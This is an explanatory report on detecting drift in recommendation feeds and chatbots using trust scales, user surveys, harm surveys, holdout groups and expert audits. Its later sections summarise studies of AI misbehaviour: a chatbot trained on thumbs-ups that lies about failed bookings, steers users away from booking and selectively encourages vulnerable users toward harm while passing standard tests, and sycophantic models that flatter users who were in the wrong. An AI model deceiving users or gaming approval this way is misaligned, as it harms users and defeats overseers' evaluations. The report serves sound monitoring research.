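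McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two dimensions but drew a different conclusion. They considered the overall average a valid measure of trust because answers to all 12 statements were highly consistent. They suggested the second dimension might be an artefact of mixing positive and negative statements.

When monitoring for drift, it is safer to keep trust and distrust scores separate, because averaging them together can conceal changes in both. Suppose a company's chatbot becomes more capable but starts to favour the company's own products. The average trust rating rises from 5.0 to 5.5, while the average distrust rating rises from 2.0 to 2.7. After reversing the distrust scores, the combined score is 5.42 both before and after. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on user trust, also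 warns against adding reversed distrust scores to trust scores.

Twelve statements are too many for frequent use, so McGrath and colleagues made a version with three, in which people rate how confident they feel in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. They tested it on descriptions of an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. In one test, the assistant had previously recommended either a good plan or one with poor reception. In another, it had either ranked plans on merit or put sponsors' plans first without telling the customer.

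| Average score out of 7 | Poor plan | Good plan | Hidden sponsorship | Ranked on merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 3.45 | 5.05 | 3.19 | 4.79 |
| Three statements | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.92 | 5.30 |

Hidden sponsorship is close to value drift, since the assistant is still competent but no longer works for the customer. The short version of the scale detected it at least as well as the full one. But a poor plan and hidden sponsorship produce similar scores, so a company couldn't tell from a fall whether its system had become less capable or had begun to serve someone else. The full scale includes statements about integrity and deception, which might help separate the two. A company that uses only four questions could add one of those statements.

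These tests also used much larger differences than a company would see early in a drift. On the full scale, the good and poor assistants were about 1.6 standard deviations apart. A study could usually detect that gap with fewer than ten people in each group, but detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 in each.

### How many people to ask

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and a company wants to know if that share falls to 57%. It is willing to accept a 5% chance of finding a change when there is none, and a 20% chance of missing a fall of this size. If it compares two separate random samples, the number of answers it needs in each is:

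(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,230

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.842 from the 20% rate. The middle term reflects how much answers vary from person to person, and the last is the square of the change the company wants to detect. Because that change is squared, the number of responses needed rises quickly as the change gets smaller.

| Change to detect | Answers needed in each survey |
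|---|---|
| 60% to 57% | 4,230 |
| 60% to 57%, with only a 10% chance of missing it | 5,660 |
| 60% to 59% | 37,800 |
| 60% to 57% among a tenth of users, and no change among the rest | 419,000 |

At a 2% response rate, the first row requires about 212,000 invitations per survey, which is feasible for a large platform but not for a clinic with a chatbot. The last row requires so many answers because a fall of three points among a tenth of users lowers the overall figure by only 0.3 points. If the company already suspects which users are affected, such as those who post in Portuguese, it can survey them separately and needs only 4,230 answers from that group.

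As with complaints, a gradual fall is harder to see from one survey to the next. If satisfaction drops by a quarter of a percentage point a month, it takes a year to go from 60% to 57%, and no two consecutive surveys of this size will differ noticeably. Without random noise, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline and the same settings as before would raise an alarm in the seventh month, when satisfaction had fallen to 58.25%.

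Companies' own experiments suggest that most changes in satisfaction are at the small end of this range. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarised public evidence and a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Participants agreed that most ranking changes affected overall satisfaction too little to detect reliably. When Facebook adopted a ranking objective in 2018 that favoured interactions between people, the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described sentiment measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

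Drift from the mission could therefore matter to some users without visibly affecting overall satisfaction. Narrower questions detect such effects better. In an Instagram study, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. A company worried about the removal of health posts should ask users about that specifically.

### What else moves the score

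A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the question measures the wrong thing or the wrong people answer it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as directly reflecting users' true satisfaction. This assumption is convenient for training an algorithm, but relying on it to detect drift is risky.

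Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that answers differed significantly between asking people whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If almost everyone agrees that a video was worth their time, the survey can't show that videos have gone from excellent to acceptable. YouTube has tried to avoid this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

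Companies can also choose the wording that suits them. Several platforms have experimented to find questions whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality, and former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question partly for this reason. Answers to a question chosen this way are weak evidence that the platform's measures are right. A company that uses a survey for monitoring should fix the wording in advance. If the wording has to change, the company should ask both versions for a while, each to a random half of the sample.

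Non-response biases a survey when people who answer differ from people who don't. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of heavy and light users. Among heavy users, 70% are satisfied and 4% answer surveys. Among light users, 50% are satisfied and 1% answer. True satisfaction is 60%, but the survey shows 66% because four fifths of the answers come from heavy users. Counting each light user's answer four times brings the figure back to 60%.

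This kind of weighting works only for characteristics the company can observe. Suppose that, among users who are otherwise identical, 60% are satisfied, but satisfied people answer 2% of the time and dissatisfied people 3%. The survey will show 50% satisfaction. As long as the response rates stay the same, the company can still follow the trend. But if dissatisfied people grow tired of surveys and their rate falls to 2%, measured satisfaction will rise to 60% without anyone becoming happier. *USM* (2024), a paper about using surveys to limit negative experiences on recommendation services, also tries to correct for bias in the answers.

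A survey inside an app misses everyone who has left. Suppose an app has 100,000 users, of whom 60,000 are satisfied. A bad update makes 6,000 of them dissatisfied, and then 10,000 dissatisfied users leave. The app now has 54,000 satisfied users out of 90,000, which is still 60%. To find the loss, the company would have to survey a random sample of the original 100,000, including those who left, of whom only 54% are still satisfied users.

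Users' expectations also change. People who try a better chatbot may become less satisfied with their old one even though it hasn't changed. People can also get used to a problem, as some of the students in the survey of online abuse had. One way to check is to show a random sample of users the same few example feeds or conversations every quarter and ask them to rate those too. Since the examples stay the same, a fall in their ratings suggests that people's standards have risen. Li used the same method to detect a change in an AI reviewer.

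Opinions of a company can affect answers about its product. Mayer and colleagues warned that research on trust becomes confused when it isn't clear who is trusting whom. When a survey asks "Do you trust Facebook?", one person may think of the moderation system, another of the chief executive and a third of other users. Suppose a company introduces a new ranking model but keeps a random 5% of its users on the old one, and in the same week its chief executive endorses a politician. If satisfaction falls from 60% to 57% in both groups, the new model probably isn't responsible, but if it falls only among users of the new model, the endorsement probably isn't the cause. This comparison can detect only drift that the new model caused. If spammers had learned to exploit both models, both groups would be equally affected.

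The most serious problem with using trust surveys to detect drift is that users may trust a system because they can't see its errors. In an accident that Lee and See describe, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A survey of the crew's trust during those hours would presumably have revealed no problem.

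The tests of the 12-statement scale show that people trust a system less once they know about a fault, but not that they will discover the fault. Participants already knew that the sky isn't brown. In the phone plan experiment, they read in the description that the assistant had hidden its sponsors, which a real customer might never learn. Similarly, people who read a health forum can't see the posts that a moderation system has wrongly removed. Some systems may even gain trust as they get worse, since experiments have found that people put more trust in chatbots that flatter them.

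### Surveys inside recommendation feeds

Most questions about trust and satisfaction are about a service as a whole, but platforms also ask people about single items immediately after they have seen them. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys in ranking. An answer about one video is less influenced by people's views of the company, and a platform can collect enough answers to train a model that predicts how everyone else would answer.

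In January 2026 Meta described a survey of this kind on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Every day it asks a random selection of users one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers daily and weights them to correct for who was asked and who replied. It then divides the answers into two classes and trains a small model to predict them, using the main ranking system's existing predictions as inputs. Meta gives a modest boost to videos the model predicts will interest a user and demotes those it predicts won't.

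Meta had previously inferred people's interests from simple rules. Viewers surveyed said that only 48.3% of the videos these rules identified as matching their interests actually did. For the new model, the figure is 63.2%. Its recall, the share of matching videos that it identifies, is 66.1%, up from 45.4%.

Meta tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84%, total engagement rose 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell 0.34%. The better ratings are encouraging but unsurprising, since Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same question. The other results are more independent of that training, though engagement is also a proxy and can rise for bad reasons.

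*Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta for a 2026 conference, describes a second survey, which asks about the future instead of the past. After a video, people rate how likely they are to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this", choosing one of five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked separate samples two other questions: whether the video matched their interests (58,872 answers) and whether it was worth their time (76,263).

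They checked the question in several ways:

- Eight people in the United States thought aloud while answering. Seven of the eight could consistently tell the question apart from the other two.
- Users' average answers for each type of content correlated with their answers on interest (0.58) and on time well spent (0.63), so the three questions overlap without being interchangeable.
- The survey appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped. Weighting by age, region, activity and time on the platform made the people who answered resemble those who didn't on these characteristics.
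- The answers helped to predict whether someone would come back the next day. Adding them to a model that already used past behaviour raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Neither of the other two questions gave a significant improvement.

The last result is a problem for anyone monitoring whether a feed serves its mission, because a company that chose survey questions for their ability to predict retention would drop "Was this video worth your time?" If the feed is supposed to show people what they value, that question is closer to the mission than one about coming back, since people can expect to return to something they regret watching.

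Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answers and used it in ranking. The ranking system boosts a video when the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76% and demotes it when the chance is below 38%. They set the 38% threshold so that about 60% of demotions would be right, so about two in five would affect videos the user would have wanted more of. The table shows results from a 14-day live test. The paper gives the changes as percentage points, but some measures, such as sessions per user, aren't percentages, so the figures are probably percentage changes.

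| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

The effect on visits is tiny, about three extra sessions per 10,000, and could be close to zero. The fall in reported content is clearer. It is also better evidence than a fall in reports over time, because the platform randomly assigned people to the two versions, so both groups should have been equally inclined to report. The researchers caution that next-day visits and a two-week test can't establish whether people benefit in the long run.

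Meta's two accounts of interest matching can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the Reels test, ranking by predicted interest improved retention, but in the second study, answers about interest did not help predict who would return. One answer about one video may be a poor predictor of whether a particular person will come back, while a feed that matches everyone's interests slightly better may bring more people back overall.

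Pinterest also uses surveys to counterbalance engagement. MediaPost reports that Pinterest's "non-engagement signals" come from in-app user surveys about the platform and independent assessments of content quality. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* quotes Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, comparing some content to a car crash that people can't look away from. A click would record only that they looked, although most would say no if asked afterwards whether they wanted to see another. A Facebook test provides some evidence that asking users makes a difference. For 15 days in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

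Once a platform ranks by predicted survey answers, the survey becomes a proxy, and optimising for it may raise the score without serving users better. For example, a model may have learned that people who watch a video to the end usually liked it. If creators start holding back the point of their videos until the end, more people will finish them and predicted satisfaction will rise, whether or not viewers like the videos more. The predictions are also often rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. A company should therefore put actual answers on its dashboard, not predicted ones.

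A gap between predictions and fresh answers is a useful warning. If the model predicts that 60% of viewers will be satisfied and only 52% of a new random sample are, something has changed since the company trained it. A company could also keep one question out of its ranking system. If answers to the question the system optimises keep improving while answers to the held-out question get worse, the system is probably exploiting the first question.

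### Asking about harm

Other surveys ask people what has happened to them. Meta's TRIPS survey, run on Facebook and Instagram, tracked the share of users who had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Such surveys can detect changes that counts of posts miss. In 2020 Instagram found that its recent product changes had made the bullying users reported less severe, but not less common.

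Instagram ran another of these surveys, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, in 2021. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later worked as a consultant for Instagram, drew public attention to the survey when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023.

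For its Neely Social Media Index, the Neely Center at the University of Southern California surveys a panel of US adults about their experiences on many platforms over the past 28 days. Because no platform runs the survey, none can change its questions or end it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the center's surveys have reproduced many of the platform companies' own findings, such as those on negative experiences with political content.

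Harm surveys usually produce much higher figures than the platforms' official statistics, but both can be right. Meta measures prevalence as a share of views, and its figures for nudity or violent content are typically a fraction of 1%. Surveys measure the share of users who have had some kind of bad experience, which is often 10% or more.

Suppose a platform has a million users, each of whom sees 1,000 posts a week, and 0.05% of views are of rule-breaking posts. If these views are spread at random, about 61% of users (0.9995^1,000) see no rule-breaking posts in a week, and the other 39% see at least one. Suppose also that one in every 100 views of a rule-breaking post leads to a user report.

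| Measure | Result for the same week |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.05% of views |
| Survey, if everyone answers accurately | 39% of users |
| User reports | 5,000, or one for every 200 users |

All three figures are correct, but they respond to different changes. If the same 500,000 views of rule-breaking content all came from 50,000 people, ten each, prevalence would still be 0.05% and there might still be 5,000 reports, but the survey figure would fall to 5%. A company that looked only at the survey would think its platform had become safer, even though a small group was now seeing far more harmful content. The company should ask people how often something happened as well as whether it did.

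Users and platforms may also define harm differently. A message from a former partner may frighten the recipient without breaking any rule, and a reviewer who knows nothing about the relationship would see nothing wrong. Many unwanted advances arrive in private messages, which a measure based on views of posts may not cover. The survey can also overestimate harm. People may include something that happened two weeks ago when asked about the last seven days, and some call a post harmful because they disagree with it.

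A company could investigate the gap by asking a random sample of survey respondents for permission to review what they saw that week. Reviewers who don't know how each person answered would label the items twice, once under the platform's rules and once under the survey's definition of harm. If most people who reported a bad experience had seen something harmful that the rules allow, both figures could be right, and the disagreement would be about what the rules should allow. If reviewers found many clear violations that the official measure had missed, that measure would be inaccurate. If they found little that met either definition, the survey question might be too broad, or the harm might depend on context that reviewers can't see.

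The trend in the gap between official figures and survey answers is more useful for detecting drift than the gap's size. When an operator quietly redefines its target, precision and prevalence are measured against the new definition, while a survey question such as "Has anyone insulted you because of your religion in the past seven days?" keeps its meaning. If a company narrows its rule on hateful content and prevalence falls while more people answer yes, the survey provides evidence that the official figures can't. This doesn't mean the change was wrong, since the company may have announced it openly, as Meta did in January 2025.

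Surveys are much less useful for rare harms, and wrongful removal is often one of them. Suppose 0.5% of users lose a legitimate post each month. A survey with 4,230 answers would include about 21 of them, too few to compare languages or topics. Detecting a rise to 0.75% would take about 15,600 answers in each survey. Mistaken answers also matter more when the harm is rare. If 1% of users who had no wrongful removal still report one, by mistake or because they wrongly believe their post followed the rules, the reported rate will be about 1.5%, and two thirds of the reports will be wrong. Appeals are usually a better way to detect this kind of drift, because the people affected identify themselves and a reviewer can check each case.

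## Experiments: when users approve of what does not serve them

Appeals can reveal wrongful removals because people object when they lose a post. But people sometimes approve of a system that is failing them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes their side, even if they were in the wrong and an apology would have saved the friendship. If the chatbot drifts towards such replies, ratings rise and complaints fall, so an alarm triggered by falling approval won't go off.

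### Tweets that hold attention

Many feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, on the assumption that people want more of what they reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested that assumption on Twitter in February 2023. For each of the 806 US users they recruited, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

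Participants had chosen which accounts to follow, so the chronological list shows roughly what those choices would produce without the algorithm. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
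| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The average answer to the survey question also improved slightly. A manager who tracked both would have seen nothing wrong, but people preferred the political tweets they would have seen without the algorithm to the ones it chose. As with complaints and precision, the problem appears only when someone breaks the results down by category.

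The audit shows that time spent and stated preferences can give opposite results, but it covers a single month, so it can't show that Twitter's feed had drifted. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, which could affect the size of the differences. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 US users with the values those users said they held. They attribute the mismatch to tensions in engagement itself.

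Asking people what they want has side effects too. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each participant had judged, scored each answer as 1 (yes), 0 (indifferent) or −1 (no), and kept the ten highest. The resulting feed was happier and less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If a platform is meant to expose people to opposing views, ranking by stated preference could move it away from that purpose while users report being happier with their feeds.

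This trade-off may be avoidable. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A real platform would also have far more than 20 posts to choose from, including more civil posts by political opponents.

### Advice that takes the user's side

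A chatbot can learn to flatter its users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

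The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the forum had judged the person to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

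The researchers measured willingness to repair the conflict by asking people how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The table compares people who received the flattering replies with those who received the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
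|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

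Yet people preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, people were also 13% more likely to say they would use the system again. Their trust in the system's competence was 6–8% higher, and their trust in its morals 6–9% higher. A company that tested both versions on its users would therefore find that the flattering one scored higher on quality, trust and expected retention, and would see these measures improve if it launched that version.

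Reading users' comments might not help either. According to the preprint, participants were about equally likely to call the flattering chatbot and the critical chatbot objective.

In the second experiment, all participants read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person was the author. People who thought they were reading AI advice trusted it less and rated it lower, but it affected their judgement just as much. A company that labelled its chatbot's advice more clearly as AI-written might therefore see trust scores fall and conclude that users had become more careful, even though its influence on them had not changed.

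The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether people were drawn to flattery or put off by criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chat, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have done nothing wrong, and a chatbot that made them less willing to apologise may have given them good advice. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because there was a consensus about who was at fault, but people may act differently in their own lives. All three experiments measured intentions straight after one session, rather than whether anyone made up with their friend.

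### Training a model on thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what might happen if a company trained a chatbot to earn its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process.

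In one setting, the user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

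In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made only 2% of these users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot had information describing these users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. After training, it encouraged the gameable users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

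Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, 2,000 of them with gameable users. It begins to give harmful encouragement in 1,500 of those 2,000, and approval among gameable users rises from 40% to 90%. A dashboard would show overall approval rising by one percentage point. Experts who audited 1,000 random conversations would find about 15 harmful ones, and far more if they concentrated on users who seemed vulnerable.

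Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models and often found little or no change. When only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

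The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so these results show what training on approval can produce but not how often. The models are also small and old by today's standards, although the effect appeared in a larger model with 27 billion parameters too. Companies have since trained models on real users' ratings, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up data, and researchers have begun to examine what real users approve of.

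### How users rate real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the team worked. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

- Reality distortion, such as confirming a user's belief that the government is spying on them
- Value judgement distortion, such as deciding for the user whether their partner is a bad person
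- Action distortion, such as writing a complete break-up message that the user sends unchanged

The researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms because they usually couldn't see what users went on to believe or do. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. On a test set, more than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe potential was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

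To find out what users thought of such conversations, the team classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Some of these conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-ups compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Higher |
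| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a judgement contrary to their values | Lower |
| Signs that the user had acted contrary to their values | Lower |

The two lower results often involved users who expressed regret, such as people who sent a message Claude had drafted and then felt it didn't sound like them. Users who had come to believe something false mostly kept believing it. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore reveal only harm that the user recognises.

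These ratings don't prove that people like being disempowered. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have been rewarding a well-written message rather than Claude's making the decision. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But the pattern appeared across all subject areas, so it can't be explained only by people rating conversations about relationships more generously. Continued use may also be a misleading measure. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues that found longer engagement when chatbots endorsed delusions, though people with stronger delusions may simply talk for longer.

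The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also grew over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This looks like drift, and the timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the people who give ratings may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, 400 of them because Claude made a basic mistake, and 30 of the other 600 are potentially disempowering. If a better model eliminates the basic mistakes and people stop rating those conversations, the share rises from 3% to 5% even though the number is still 30.

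A monthly random sample of all conversations would avoid this problem. Sharma and colleagues couldn't reconstruct one for past months because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. A company that wants a baseline has to classify a sample each month and keep the totals, which it can do without keeping the conversations.

The team also tested whether training would reinforce the users' preference. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 conversations that might invite a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote up to 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness chose the best. Choosing from more replies made little difference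 to how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The result is more reassuring than the simulations by Williams and colleagues, because the preference model didn't reproduce the bias in users' ratings. But it didn't correct the problem either, and the model that graded the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

### Feedback buttons that change little

Negative feedback may be safer to rely on, since few people press "Not interested" under a video they enjoyed, but it may not affect what a system shows them. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* describes a study of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. According to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022), the study covered more than half a billion recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022.

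The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little* explains that pressing it sent YouTube a different signal depending on which group the volunteer was in. For a control group, it sent nothing. The Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* describes the test as randomised, so differences between the groups should reflect the signals and not the kind of person who uses each button. Mozilla reports how many unwanted recommendations each one prevented:

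| Signal | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Still shown, out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

YouTube objected that the study's method didn't account for how its controls work. The results do depend on what counts as unwanted. In one example, a user removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week and broke her bones. If YouTube then recommends a video about a father's strange diet, it has ignored the user's wishes only if they meant to reject the whole genre. A button that affects only one video can work as designed and still disappoint a user who wanted to stop seeing similar ones.

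The study also surveyed 2,757 participants and found that people felt the controls made no difference, although the experiment had found a small effect. People who think a button is useless may stop pressing it, just as they may stop filing reports if they think reporting is useless.

Giving the feedback more influence also has a risk: the system may learn to avoid the feedback without fixing the problem, as the booking chatbot did when it hid its errors.

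### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. People now usually state Goodhart's law more generally, saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Thumbs-ups can favor replies that don't serve users. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, and users approve of 80% of the sound ones, 60% of the plainly worded unsound ones and 95% of the unsound ones that flatter them. Flattering replies are rare at first, but the chatbot learns to flatter when the company trains it to earn approval.

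| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound replies | 900 | 600 |
| Unsound replies, plain | 90 | 50 |
| Unsound replies, flattering | 10 | 350 |
| Overall approval | 78% | 84% |
| Share of approved replies that are sound | 92% | 57% |
| Share of other replies that are sound | 83% | 76% |

Before training, a thumbs-up was modest evidence that a reply was sound, but after training it was evidence that the reply was unsound. This happened because the chatbot had moved towards the replies for which approval was most misleading, not because users' tastes had changed. Approval rose by six percentage points while the share of sound replies fell by 30.

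The booking chatbot went through the same change. At first, a bad rating often meant that a booking had failed. Once the chatbot had learned to lie, users gave good ratings to failed bookings too, so the ratings no longer showed that the tool was faulty.

Training on a proxy doesn't always do harm. Survey-based ranking at Facebook improved how well videos matched people's interests. But a company that trains a system on a signal can't rely on the same signal to check it. If a system is trained on approval, approval would rise whether the system had improved or had learned to exploit the measure.

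An alarm on a signal used to train the system should therefore respond to rises as well as falls. If approval jumps after an update and nobody can explain why, someone should read a random sample of the newly approved replies. This would catch a sudden turn to flattery, though a gradual one might look like steady progress.

### Delayed judgements, holdout groups and separate signals

One common reply is that companies should wait until users have seen the consequences before asking them. This would work well for the booking chatbot, because people who arrive at an airport without a ticket know that it lied. It would also catch some of the regret that Sharma and colleagues found.

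People don't always discover that a system has misled them. In the December 2025 sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 720) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% (about 270) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Most of the users with false beliefs showed no regret, so they would probably say yes if asked later whether Claude had helped. So might people whom a chatbot has persuaded that they were right in a quarrel. Asking about events is safer than asking for opinions. A user can answer "Are you and your friend speaking again?" without realising that the advice was bad, although friendships can fail for many other reasons.

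Delayed answers also become a target for optimisation if the company trains on them. Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training and expected any manipulation to become more effective as methods for optimising long-term results improved.

Another proposal is to keep a random group of users, perhaps 1%, on an old version of the system for a year or more. Comparing this group with everyone else can reveal the combined effect of many updates whose individual effects are too small to detect. However, the company still has to choose which measure to compare. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people would be more likely to return to a flattering chatbot, so comparing retention could favour the version that had drifted.

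On a social network, the holdout group can drift too. Milli and colleagues note that a ranking algorithm influences which accounts people follow and what creators post, so it gradually changes chronological feeds as well. Suppose 20% of the posts in everyone's feed are angry, and a new algorithm that rewards anger leads creators to write more angry posts. After a year, 35% of the posts in most users' feeds are angry, compared with 28% in the holdout group's. Comparing the two groups shows an effect of seven percentage points, but the share of angry posts in most users' feeds has risen by 15. Milli and colleagues raise the same concern about an earlier experiment, which ran for up to three months and found that Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms had no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents. That experiment couldn't measure changes in what everyone was posting.

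A third option, and the most direct answer to Goodhart's law, is to keep one signal out of training and use it only as a check. The signal must be one that flattery doesn't also improve. In the sycophancy experiments, ratings of quality, trust and willingness to return all rose together, so a company that trained on quality ratings and held back the trust survey would wrongly take the survey as confirmation that training had worked. One possible check is whether replies consider the other person's point of view. The flattering replies in those experiments were less likely to do so, and a reviewer can assess this without asking the user.

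The check also has to cover the situations in which the system goes wrong. Williams and colleagues hadn't trained their chatbots on the public sycophancy and toxicity tests, yet those tests missed much of the harm, probably because they didn't include the kinds of conversation in which it occurred. A random sample of the chatbots' real conversations would include those kinds of conversation.

Staff can also turn a separate signal into a target without using it in training. If they test 20 equally good versions on the held-back survey, with a random error of one percentage point in each score, the best scorer will appear about 1.9 points better than average by chance alone. If they launch that version, the company should measure it again with new respondents. Staff who repeatedly reject versions because of low scores are also optimising for the survey, only more slowly than a training algorithm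 would.

An expert audit of random conversations meets most of these conditions, as long as the experts' standards stay the same and nobody trains the system on their verdicts. In the thumbs-up example, experts who checked 200 replies before training and 200 after would find about 20 unsound ones the first time and 80 the second. To catch the drift early, they would need to check more replies, about 1,770 each time for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% sound replies to 87%.

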